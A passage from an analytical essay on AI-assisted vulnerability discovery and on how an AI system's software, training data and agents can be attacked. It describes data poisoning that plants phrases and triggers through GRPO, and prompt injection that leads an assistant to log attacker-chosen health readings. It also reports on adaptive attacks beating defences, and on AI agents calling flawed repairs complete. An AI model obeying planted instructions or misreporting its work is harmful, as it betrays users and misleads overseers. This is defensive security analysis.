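Repair capacity doubles from 1 to 2 while flaws still arrive at a rate of 0.8, so spare capacity grows sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. The rate of discovery only doubles, and attackers overtake it. This seems odd at first, because the average flaw now lasts less than a third as long as before (2.8 units of time instead of 9).

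The researchers chose these numbers as an example and did not measure them. With slightly different numbers, the same doubling helps the defender. If each attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the expected number of exploits under the formula falls from about 8.7 to 4.4. The infinite average also depends on an endless supply of attackers. In a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades, the average stays finite. So the model proves only that equal progress on both sides can favour attackers.

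The number of exploits is also the wrong thing for the owner of an AI system to count, because the weights only need to be stolen once. A simpler and more useful result from the model is the chance that the defender finds a given flaw first, which is δ/(δ + *a*) against a single attacker who finds flaws at rate *a*. Against an attacker nine times as fast, the defender would find only one flaw in ten first, and would still have to repair it in time.

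### The backlog in practice

Anthropic's public records show how such a backlog can build up. In April 2026, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to their maintainers.

By November 2, VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) showed that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes in the previous two months.

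Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gave a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) said the figures differ because Anthropic includes any flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck used the narrower label in the ledger. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no released fix.

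That share should rise, since more than 60% of the entries had been in the ledger for less than two months. Some reports also don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six described vulnerabilities of low severity.

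The human work of checking and reporting flaws also limits how quickly maintainers learn about them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and judged 94% of those to be real. The company said it was holding back some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity to report them. An attacker with a similar model might find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck noted that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

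Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, rechecks every finding, and sends maintainers a demonstration they can reproduce. Maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is a much smaller load for maintainers, and KIberblick is describing its own work, but the result suggests that better reports can shorten the confirmation step.

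The ledger covers only open-source software, much of it maintained by small teams. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, mostly outside public view, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Companies with paid engineers can move more of them to repairs, but other work suffers. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), citing foreign press accounts, reports that Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, had heard from executives elsewhere who expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months, according to *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* (Jacobs).

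### How well AI-written fixes hold

If people are the bottleneck, AI could take over more of the work of writing, reviewing and testing fixes, and computers could install them automatically. Whether this is safe depends on how good the fixes are.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on both attack and repair. A model may have seen the published fix for a well-known flaw during its training, so the researchers built five test environments around flaws without a public solution. They had investigated four of the cases themselves and constructed the fifth. Each agent had three hours to exploit a flaw or repair it. Fixed test programs scored the results from 0 to 1, and a repair had to leave the software working. These are the averages for seven combinations of a model and its tools:

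| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The two scores use different criteria, so a small gap means little, but in two of the environments none of the seven systems earned any credit for a repair. Elsewhere, in two separate sets of cryptography tasks, agents scored higher on repair than on attack.

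The researchers also tested the models on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer model exploited 40 more flaws but repaired only three more. This pattern would be worrying if it were general, but two models from one company can't establish that.

A fix can also stop one exploit but leave another way in. In the upload program described earlier, a careless fix might reject the exact file the attacker sent but accept a slightly different one. Heldt and colleagues tried other exploits in 524 intervals between software changes when the original exploit no longer worked. At least one succeeded in 92 of them, or 18%. Some of the intervals fell while the agents were still working, so this is not the failure rate of finished fixes.

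In another experiment, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent, which could read the change, responded. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but the researchers also counted a win for the attacker when the repair broke the program. They examined only five rounds closely enough to tell what had happened to the patch.

The agents were poor judges of their own work. In the nonpublic environments, 9 of the 12 repairs with a known score that agents called complete fell short of full marks. A software maker that released such fixes unchecked would often ship a program that was broken or still vulnerable. Stronger models may do better (the study did not include GPT-6 Cyber), and human fixes can be incomplete too. After the October release, PHP's developers advised users to keep one feature switched off because it was still possible, though unlikely, for an attacker to run code,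 according to the project's *News Archive* (2026).

### Faster updates and temporary measures

Firefox is the best evidence that a well-run project can keep up. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that a single release had fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, and argued that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The argument is that flaws which only expensive experts could find used to favour attackers, who needed just one, and that cheap discovery lets the makers find them all first. (That depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out.)

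Mozilla had also found ways to reduce the work of confirming reports. As Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained, anyone could easily produce false reports, but answering them took a lot of work. Within a few months, better models and methods of filtering their output made the reports useful. Since September, Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often, and its developers use AI to fix flaws as well as find them. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, they hide the details of a repaired flaw until most users have the update. Attackers who can compare the old and new versions may not need those details.

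Firefox has paid engineers and controls its own releases, so its success doesn't carry over to a volunteer project or to a network device without an update system. Automatic installation also spreads a faulty fix as quickly as a good one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has reportedly warned that the many newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

Owners can sometimes protect a machine before they install a fix. A filter in front of a program can block requests that look like a known attack, as Cloudflare's did for one organisation in the PaperCut campaign. Filtering works badly against PHP2Shell because the attack has no telltale string of characters. According to Fastly, an attacker only has to make a request fail at a particular moment.

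The remaining option is to disconnect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to install the PHP fix at once or take their systems offline until they could. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took websites down, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice. A few hours offline would cost an AI company far less than permanent isolation, and would protect its system while it waited for a fix. But the company has to know about a flaw to know when to disconnect, and a stronger attacker would try to use flaws that nobody else has found.

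## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

A stronger attacker needs a flaw that nobody has repaired, so in the long run a program's safety depends on how many flaws it contains. If there are few, each repair removes a noticeable share of them and defenders may eventually find the last one, but a program can have so many that years of repairs leave attackers with almost as many to use as before.

Suppose a program has 50 flaws and an attacker has found one of them at random. If the program's makers, searching separately, repair 40 flaws, the chance that they repair the attacker's is 80%. If the program has 50,000 flaws, the same number of repairs reduces that chance to 0.08%.

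Programmers often measure the density of flaws per thousand lines of code. OpenAI's agents exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, or roughly one for every 3,000 lines they read. The true density was higher unless the agents found every flaw.

### Whether old software gets safer

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the work that goes into finding and repairing flaws has a measurable effect. Because a published fix also helps attackers, it reduces the total damage only if they were likely enough to find the flaw anyway. Rescorla wrote the condition like this:

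```
p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public
```

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, C_private is the damage attackers do while only they know of it, and C_public is the damage once everyone knows. If C_private is a quarter of C_public, disclosing the flaw is worthwhile only if *p* is above 80%. In a program with a huge number of flaws, *p* would be tiny, so it would be better to say nothing about the flaw.

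That conclusion applies to the total damage across all users. An owner who installs every fix immediately suffers almost no public damage, so any fix is worth having for that owner. But how much the fix helps still depends on *p*, because most fixes in a program full of flaws close holes that no attacker would have found.

To learn whether flaws run out, Rescorla looked at how fast people find them. A standard model from research on software reliability assumes that people find a constant share *b* of the remaining flaws in each period. If a program starts with *N* flaws, the rate of discovery after time *t* is then

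```
rate = N × b × e^(−b×t)
```

With 500 flaws and *b* = 0.1 per month, people find about 50 a month at first and 15 a month a year later. If the supply is practically endless, the rate stays flat. Rescorla could not rule out a flat rate over long periods for any given piece of software. The data were too weak to show a decline, but they don't prove that the rate was flat.

Ozment and Schechter found a decline two years later, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and separated the flaws present at the start from those added with new code. Reports of the original flaws became rarer over time, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years, and original flaws made up 62% of all those reported during the study.

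These studies measured searches by people with limited time. AI should raise *b*, so a given stock of flaws should shrink faster. But AI may also find flaws that people would never have found, in which case the stock was larger than anyone could have estimated from the old reports.

### Counting flaws that nobody has found

There is a way to estimate the number of unknown flaws from two separate searches of the same program. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in a second catch have marks. If the first search finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws turn up in both, the estimated total is

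```
N = n₁ × n₂ / m
```

Suppose the first search found 200 flaws and the second found 100, with 40 in common. The second search then found 20% of the flaws from the first. If it also found 20% of all the flaws in the program, the 100 flaws it found imply a total of 500. Together the searches found 260 different flaws (200 + 100 − 40), which leaves 240 that neither has found.

The weak point is the assumption that the second search finds the same share of all flaws as it does of the ones already known. Two searches that use similar methods tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and then the estimate is too low. In the example, the program might contain another 600 flaws that are too subtle for either search. The results would be exactly the same, and the formula would still give 500 when the true number was 1,100. (The error can also go the other way. If the searchers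 deliberately look in different places, they have few finds in common and the estimate is too high.)

Real measurements of this overlap vary a lot. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* described a model, presented by Katie Moussouris, in which attackers and defenders had 9% of flaws in common in young software but only 0.8% in mature software. This is probably because the easy flaws in mature software are already gone, and two people rarely find the same hard one.

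Two studies from 2017 used records of actual flaws. Ablon and Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders independently discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, most of them reported to software makers, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The RAND figure is more relevant to the owner of an AI system, because that study compared a secret stockpile with public discoveries. Herr and colleagues mostly measured overlap among people who report flaws, and those people often use the same tools.

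AI may be increasing the overlap, since many people now search for flaws with the same few models. The surge of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger is one sign of an increase. A larger overlap helps a defender against ordinary criminals, because the defender can search first with the model they are likely to use. It helps much less against an attacker with a better model than anyone else has.

OpenAI's Linux test allows a similar rough calculation. Of the 948 flaws it found, 588 were zero-days, so somebody already knew of the other 360, or 38%. If the 948 were a representative sample of the exploitable flaws still in the kernel, earlier searchers had together found 38% of them. The real share was probably lower, because the test and the earlier searchers would both have tended to find the easier flaws.

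### Why a finite number isn't zero

Now suppose a program has exactly 500 flaws, and its defender has a 99% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On average, five flaws remain. To have even a 50% chance of catching them all, the defender would need a 99.86% chance of catching each one.

The danger from the last five flaws depends on the attacker's ability to find them. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each one has a 67% chance of finding at least one. But if the attacker uses the same model as the defender, and the model misses the same flaws for both, the attacker may find nothing. The risk therefore depends on how many flaws the attacker can find that the defender can't. A defender with better tools than the attacker could reduce that number to zero even if the program still has flaws.

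A defender with weaker tools than a superintelligence is at a disadvantage, because the attacker may be able to find flaws that were too hard for the defender to find. Repeating the same search won't help much, since it will mostly miss the same flaws.

### The Firefox series

Firefox is a good test of whether flaws run out, because several AI models have searched it in turn and Mozilla publishes what it repairs. Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken* gives a baseline of 258 security flaws repaired in 2025, about 22 a month.

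| Date | What the number covers | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All repairs, monthly average | 22 |
| Early 2026 | Found with Claude Opus 4.6, repaired in Firefox 148 | 22 |
| April 2026 | Found with Claude Mythos Preview, repaired in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| April 2026 | All repairs in the month | 423 |
| October 27 | All repairs in Firefox 159 | 167 |
| November 10 | All repairs in Firefox 160 | over 100 |
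| November 24 | All repairs in Firefox 161 | 110 |
| By November 2026 | High-severity flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

The first search began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs sent by websites, and then spread to the rest of the browser. Besides the 22 vulnerabilities, the model found 90 other bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reported that some of the less serious finds were of a type fuzzers usually catch, but the model also found kinds of logical error fuzzers had missed. Mozilla expected a large backlog of such flaws in other widely used software.

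The stronger Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, twelve times as many, in a browser that had just been through an AI search. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. Some were very old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years. Of the other 152 flaws Mozilla fixed in April, outsiders had reported 41 and Mozilla had found 111 itself, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing.

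GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, told Help Net Security that it did so even after several generations of leading models had helped to harden the browser. ETV Bharat reported that the model also showed that 30 known problems were more severe than people had thought.

The apparent decline in the later totals since April is hard to interpret because Mozilla has changed how it lists flaws. It used to group many of the memory flaws it found itself under one catalogue number, so three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Mozilla announced in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) that each such bug now gets its own entry. Tamindir therefore warned in *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) against comparing the 167 entries for Firefox 159 directly with those for earlier versions.

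However, April's figure of 423 counts individual bugs, so it can be roughly compared with the new entries. Firefox now releases a new version every two weeks. Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) reported at least 100 security fixes in the first November version, and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026) reported 110 in the second. Together, the two versions had about half as many fixes as April's total and nearly ten times the monthly average for 2025.

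This series does not show that Firefox is running out of flaws. The number of repairs may have fallen because few flaws are left, or because Mozilla searched less intensively than in April. Rising numbers don't show that the supply is endless either, since each new model was better at searching. A clean test would be to run one model over the same code repeatedly, with the same effort, and check whether it found less each time. In this series, the models, the effort and the code all changed.

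Mozilla's searches also didn't cover the whole browser. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws and that it was scanning mainly files and functions chosen by people and automated signals. Some of the 81 flaws may come from code that Mythos Preview never examined, and others may be new. But it is very unlikely that these two explanations account for all 81, so a thorough search by the best model of April almost certainly left serious flaws for the best model of November to find.

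Tamindir counted 167 flaws in the credits for Firefox 159. Mozilla's own team reported 102, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. Outsiders therefore still found 65 of the flaws, or 39%, and a hostile outsider could have kept such flaws secret.

None of these numbers is a count of finished attacks. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when it sees certain memory errors, without checking whether anyone can build an exploit from them. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few rights, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape it. But Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reported that 13 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 159 allowed an escape from the sandbox.

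### Mozilla's claim that it can find them all

When Mozilla announced the 271 repairs in April, it claimed that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that defenders will soon be able to "find them all". It argued that programmers divide Firefox into modules so that a person can reason about whether each one is correct, which limits how complicated a flaw can be. Mozilla had found no type of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. It also hadn't seen the model find anything that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubted that later models would discover entirely new kinds of flaw.

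According to Jacobs, Firefox's Bobby Holley said that automated techniques now cover the whole range of bugs that cause vulnerabilities, "as far as we can tell".

A fixed program almost certainly has a finite number of flaws, but there is much less support for the claim that defenders can find them all. A model that can find every *type* of flaw can still miss many individual ones, as the 81 later finds suggest. When people judge that an expert could also have found the flaws a model found, they learn nothing about the flaws it missed. A superintelligence might find errors in the interaction of many modules that no person would think to check together. The modular design Mozilla points to makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out.

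Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. A commenter objected that writing incorrect software and then hunting for bugs never produces correct software, because searching harder always turns up more. The commenter preferred to design programs to be correct and then prove that they are.

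Mozilla's experience partly supports this reader. Many objects in a JavaScript program share a template called a prototype, and changing the template changes how all of them behave. Some researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes in the browser's main process, which has more rights. Mozilla changed the design so that these prototypes are frozen by default, rather than repairing each escape separately.

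When Mozilla's engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw the system try this route many times and fail. The change had blocked every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. This is a different way of reducing the supply of flaws. The engineers didn't need to know how many ways there were to misuse a prototype, or find each of them before an attacker did. (The result covers the models Mozilla used, and a stronger one might find a way around the frozen prototypes.)

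Similar changes could remove a large share of the remaining flaws. In Firefox 159, 97 of the 167 flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Mozilla already uses Rust for parts of Firefox, but wrote that it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code and that Rust prevents only certain types of flaw. For smaller programs, mathematical proof can rule out whole types of flaw.

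### When both sides search harder

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the advantage may shift from one side to the other. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. It compares a defender to a country building a wall along its border. Walling half the border achieves little, because the attacker goes around it. The second half closes the border, so it is worth far more than the first.

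Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the search for software flaws to follow the same pattern, which they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, extra effort mostly helps the attacker, who finds flaws in places the defender hasn't covered. At high levels, the defender has covered nearly everything, and the extra flaws the attacker finds are mostly ones the defender has already repaired.

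A simplified version with 500 flaws shows the effect. Suppose that each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, that the two sides search independently, and that the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If the probability is *p*, the expected number of such flaws is 500 × *p* × (1 − *p*):

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker has found | Chance that there is at least one |
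|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 45 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 125 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 45 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 5% |

As both sides search better, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises until each side finds 50% of them, then falls. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is still almost certain to have one when both sides find 99% of them. The owner of an AI system would be reasonably safe only near the bottom of the table.

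Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that AI will in effect increase the number of flaws that both sides can find. If their argument holds, AI could make attacks easier for a while and much harder later. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also expects AI to favour defence in the long run after a difficult transition.

The table depends on assumptions that may fail. One is that the defender keeps investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this its main reservation about the result, pointing out that an attacker who invests at all will gain the advantage over a company that invests nothing. Another is that the defender's repairs arrive before the attacks, which they often don't.

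The assumption of equal ability matters most when the attacker is a superintelligence. If the attacker finds 99.9% of the 500 flaws and the defender finds 90%, the attacker alone has found about 50 of them, compared with 0.5 when both find 99.9%. And if the defender's tools cannot detect 2% of the flaws, those 10 will remain however much the defender spends on using them. The defender would need better tools or a program without those flaws.

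### New code brings new flaws

All of these calculations assume that the program stays the same, but most programs change every week. Suppose that programmers add 10 new flaws to a program each month, and that defenders find and repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws eventually settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10, the same as the number added. It settles there whether the program started with 500 flaws or 5,000.

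AI could push this number up, because it writes so much code. If it tripled the amount of new code, and each line was as likely as before to contain a flaw, the program would gain 30 flaws a month and settle at 150. Alongside its claim about finding all defects, Mozilla warned that AI-assisted development may produce programs too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws may then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The argument that all defects can be found depends on people being able to understand the program, so it would not apply to such programs.

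AI can also check new code before anyone uses it. Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as its programmers submit it. If such scans caught 90% of the 30 new flaws each month, only 3 a month would reach users, and the total number of flaws would settle at 15 instead of 150. Defenders have an advantage here because attackers can't exploit code that isn't running yet. However, a scan catches only the flaws that the defender's model can detect, and a stronger attacker would look for the 3 that the scan missed.

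The owner of an AI system can also add less code. If a company kept the program around its model small and changed it only to repair flaws, the number of flaws would keep falling instead of settling at a fixed level. The company would have to do without new features and check its repairs carefully, since a bad repair also adds a flaw.

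## The ways into an AI system

Most AI systems are useful only if they read text written by strangers, and they learn from more data than anyone could check line by line. An attacker can therefore target the model itself as well as the software that runs it, however small that software is.

### Flaws in the software around the model

An attacker gains control of a machine by sending this software something its programmers did not expect, as with the upload program described earlier. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, and Help Net Security reported that more than 1,500 of them became public in 2026. The 2026 vulnerabilities make up roughly 2% to 4% of all flaws disclosed in the first eight months of that year.

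About half of the 2026 flaws, 782 in all, were in agent orchestration frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). These programs connect a model to tools such as databases and email, and pass the result of each step to the next. Some let the user add a step that runs code. An attacker who can submit a series of steps, or plant instructions that the model passes to the code-running step, can also run code. The owner can remove that step, or run it on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot connect to other machines.

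Another 212 flaws were in serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Nearly a quarter of these came from two mistakes. Some programs accept commands without a password. Others let an outsider trick a server into sending a request on the outsider's behalf, and because the request comes from inside the network, the firewall does not stop it. Google warned that such flaws can let attackers copy a model. The long-standing defences are to require a password on every connection, including internal ones, and to limit the addresses a server may contact.

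Google knows of attacks using only a handful of these 2,076 flaws and has not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure, though a careful spy could have escaped notice.

Some attackers start with the tools programmers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* described a criminal group that published tampered versions of open-source packages, which passed the automated trust checks of AI coding tools. The group also hid malicious files in the folders where coding assistants work. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reported that North Korean attackers changed one assistant's settings so that starting it also downloaded a back door. This attack did not require fooling the model.

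### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant material in the data from which a model learns. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explains how this can work when several participants train a model together. Each participant contributes worked answers to a set of problems, and a program scores the answers, mainly by checking their format and their final result. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

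```
advantage = (score − average score) / spread of the scores
```

If two of four answers are right (score 1) and two are wrong (score 0), the average and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes every word in an answer with a positive advantage more likely. So an attacker submits a correct answer with an unwanted phrase in the middle of the reasoning. The scoring program ignores the phrase, the answer gets +1, and the other participants' models learn the phrase along with the solution.

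A company that trains only on its own machines avoids this version of the attack, but it still has to get its training data from somewhere. It can record where each piece came from, filter out suspicious material and test the finished model. Testing is the weakest of these defences, because a model can learn to misbehave only in response to a particular phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it. Disconnecting the model from networks after training doesn't help, because the unwanted behaviour is already in the weights.

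Agents that keep notes between tasks give attackers a similar opening after training, because a false note can mislead the agent weeks later. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, lists digital signatures on stored notes as one possible defence. A signature shows who wrote a note and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the note is true. An agent fooled by a web page may sign a false note itself.

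### Prompt injection

Modern processors can block data from running as code, but a language model has no equivalent protection. The model receives its owner's rules, the user's request and the web page it is reading all as text, and it has to work out which parts to obey.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give an example from their tests at Google DeepMind. A user asks an AI assistant to book a tutoring session. The assistant uses a booking program, which returns a confirmation, but an attacker has added text to it. If the attack works, the assistant next enters blood pressure and heart rate readings, chosen by the attacker, in a health tracker.

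Developers defend against such attacks in three main ways. They train the model to ignore instructions in material it reads, they add a filter that looks for planted instructions, or they restrict what the agent can do no matter how it interprets the text.

Early tests of these defences used fixed lists of attacks, and by mid-2025 the newest models resisted nearly all of them. But real attackers can change an attack that fails. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having a language model rewrite its attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that the success rate against twelve well-known defences rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

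*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same weakness in defences that depend on a model's judgement. It tested ten defences with attacks that an AI improved over several attempts. One of them, a filter called PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on a small OpenAI model, but the improved attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Some other defences offered protection, especially those that restricted the agent's actions.

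*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets from its instructions, tested against nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default protections on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only set of defences that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

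If those 15,000 attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.02%. But a stronger attacker would not pick attacks at random from the same pool. The check also works only for information that code can recognise. Writing code that recognises bad advice is much harder than searching an answer for a known password.

A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist fixed attacks, and also reports a test with an adaptive attack. Against most of the models and defences tested, the attacking program never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not present this as evidence that its defence works, and leaves open whether the defence can resist adaptive attackers.

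### A stronger attacker against a stronger model

Kurakin and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests. They built 100 scenarios like the tutoring example and had 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, attack each one. Each agent could try up to 20 versions of the planted text, for a total of up to 320 per scenario. The agents saw how the defending model reacted, shared notes and copied the most promising versions from one another. An attack counted as a success only if the model used the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

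With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test, as the attacker, the defending models resisted in these shares of the scenarios:

| Defending model | Up to 150 tries | Up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

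Attacks succeeded against the best of the recent Gemini models in a third of the scenarios, although in an earlier test less than 1% of attacks written by people in a public contest had succeeded against these models. If an attacker could try five such scenarios, and each attack independently had a 66% chance of failing, the chance that all five would fail is about 13% (0.66^5).

These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Google had switched off the separate filters that normally protect its models. The planted requests were also harmless, which gave models less reason to refuse than a request to delete files would have. The researchers chose harmless requests to test whether models follow strangers' instructions, and noted that several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. In a smaller test with the filters on, a weaker attacker and only 25 tries, attacks on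 Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the filters.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker was more capable. Over 150 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of the scenarios against a copy of itself, but in only 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. Argon gave up on poor ideas sooner and was better at making the planted request look like a necessary part of the user's task. As the defender, Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario, as long as they could not see its reasoning. A superintelligence would be a stronger attacker than any of these models, and nobody can test a defence against one yet.

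Restrictions on the agent's actions are more promising because they don't depend on the model recognizing the trick. In the tutoring example, a program outside the model could detect that the user had asked only for a booking, and block the health tracker until the user asks for it. No wording in the confirmation can change the program's rule. An attacker could still make the assistant book the wrong session, since the rule allows bookings. Such rules are also harder to write for an agent with a broad task, such as running a company's computers, because it may legitimately need almost any tool.

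### Inputs that make a model err

An attacker can mislead a model without giving it any instructions, by finding an input on which it makes a bad mistake. For example, small changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. Models may keep making such mistakes even after they become good at their task.

The board game Go provides a test, because the best Go programs have long been far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when planning a move. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it.

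The attacker let KataGo surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The trick also beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it.

People can easily learn to avoid this trap, so it seemed likely that KataGo could too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

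The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. In these results, a higher search setting means that the defending program examines more possible continuations before each move:

| Defence | New attack | Search setting | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on known positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
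| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker almost always lost if KataGo searched long enough. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computing that went into training KataGo, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring.

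*ResTNet* (2024) later combined the old and new types of network and greatly reduced the success rate of an existing ring attack from an average of 70%. This is progress against a known attack, but the earlier defences also stopped known attacks and failed when someone trained a new attack.

### Whether being capable protects a model

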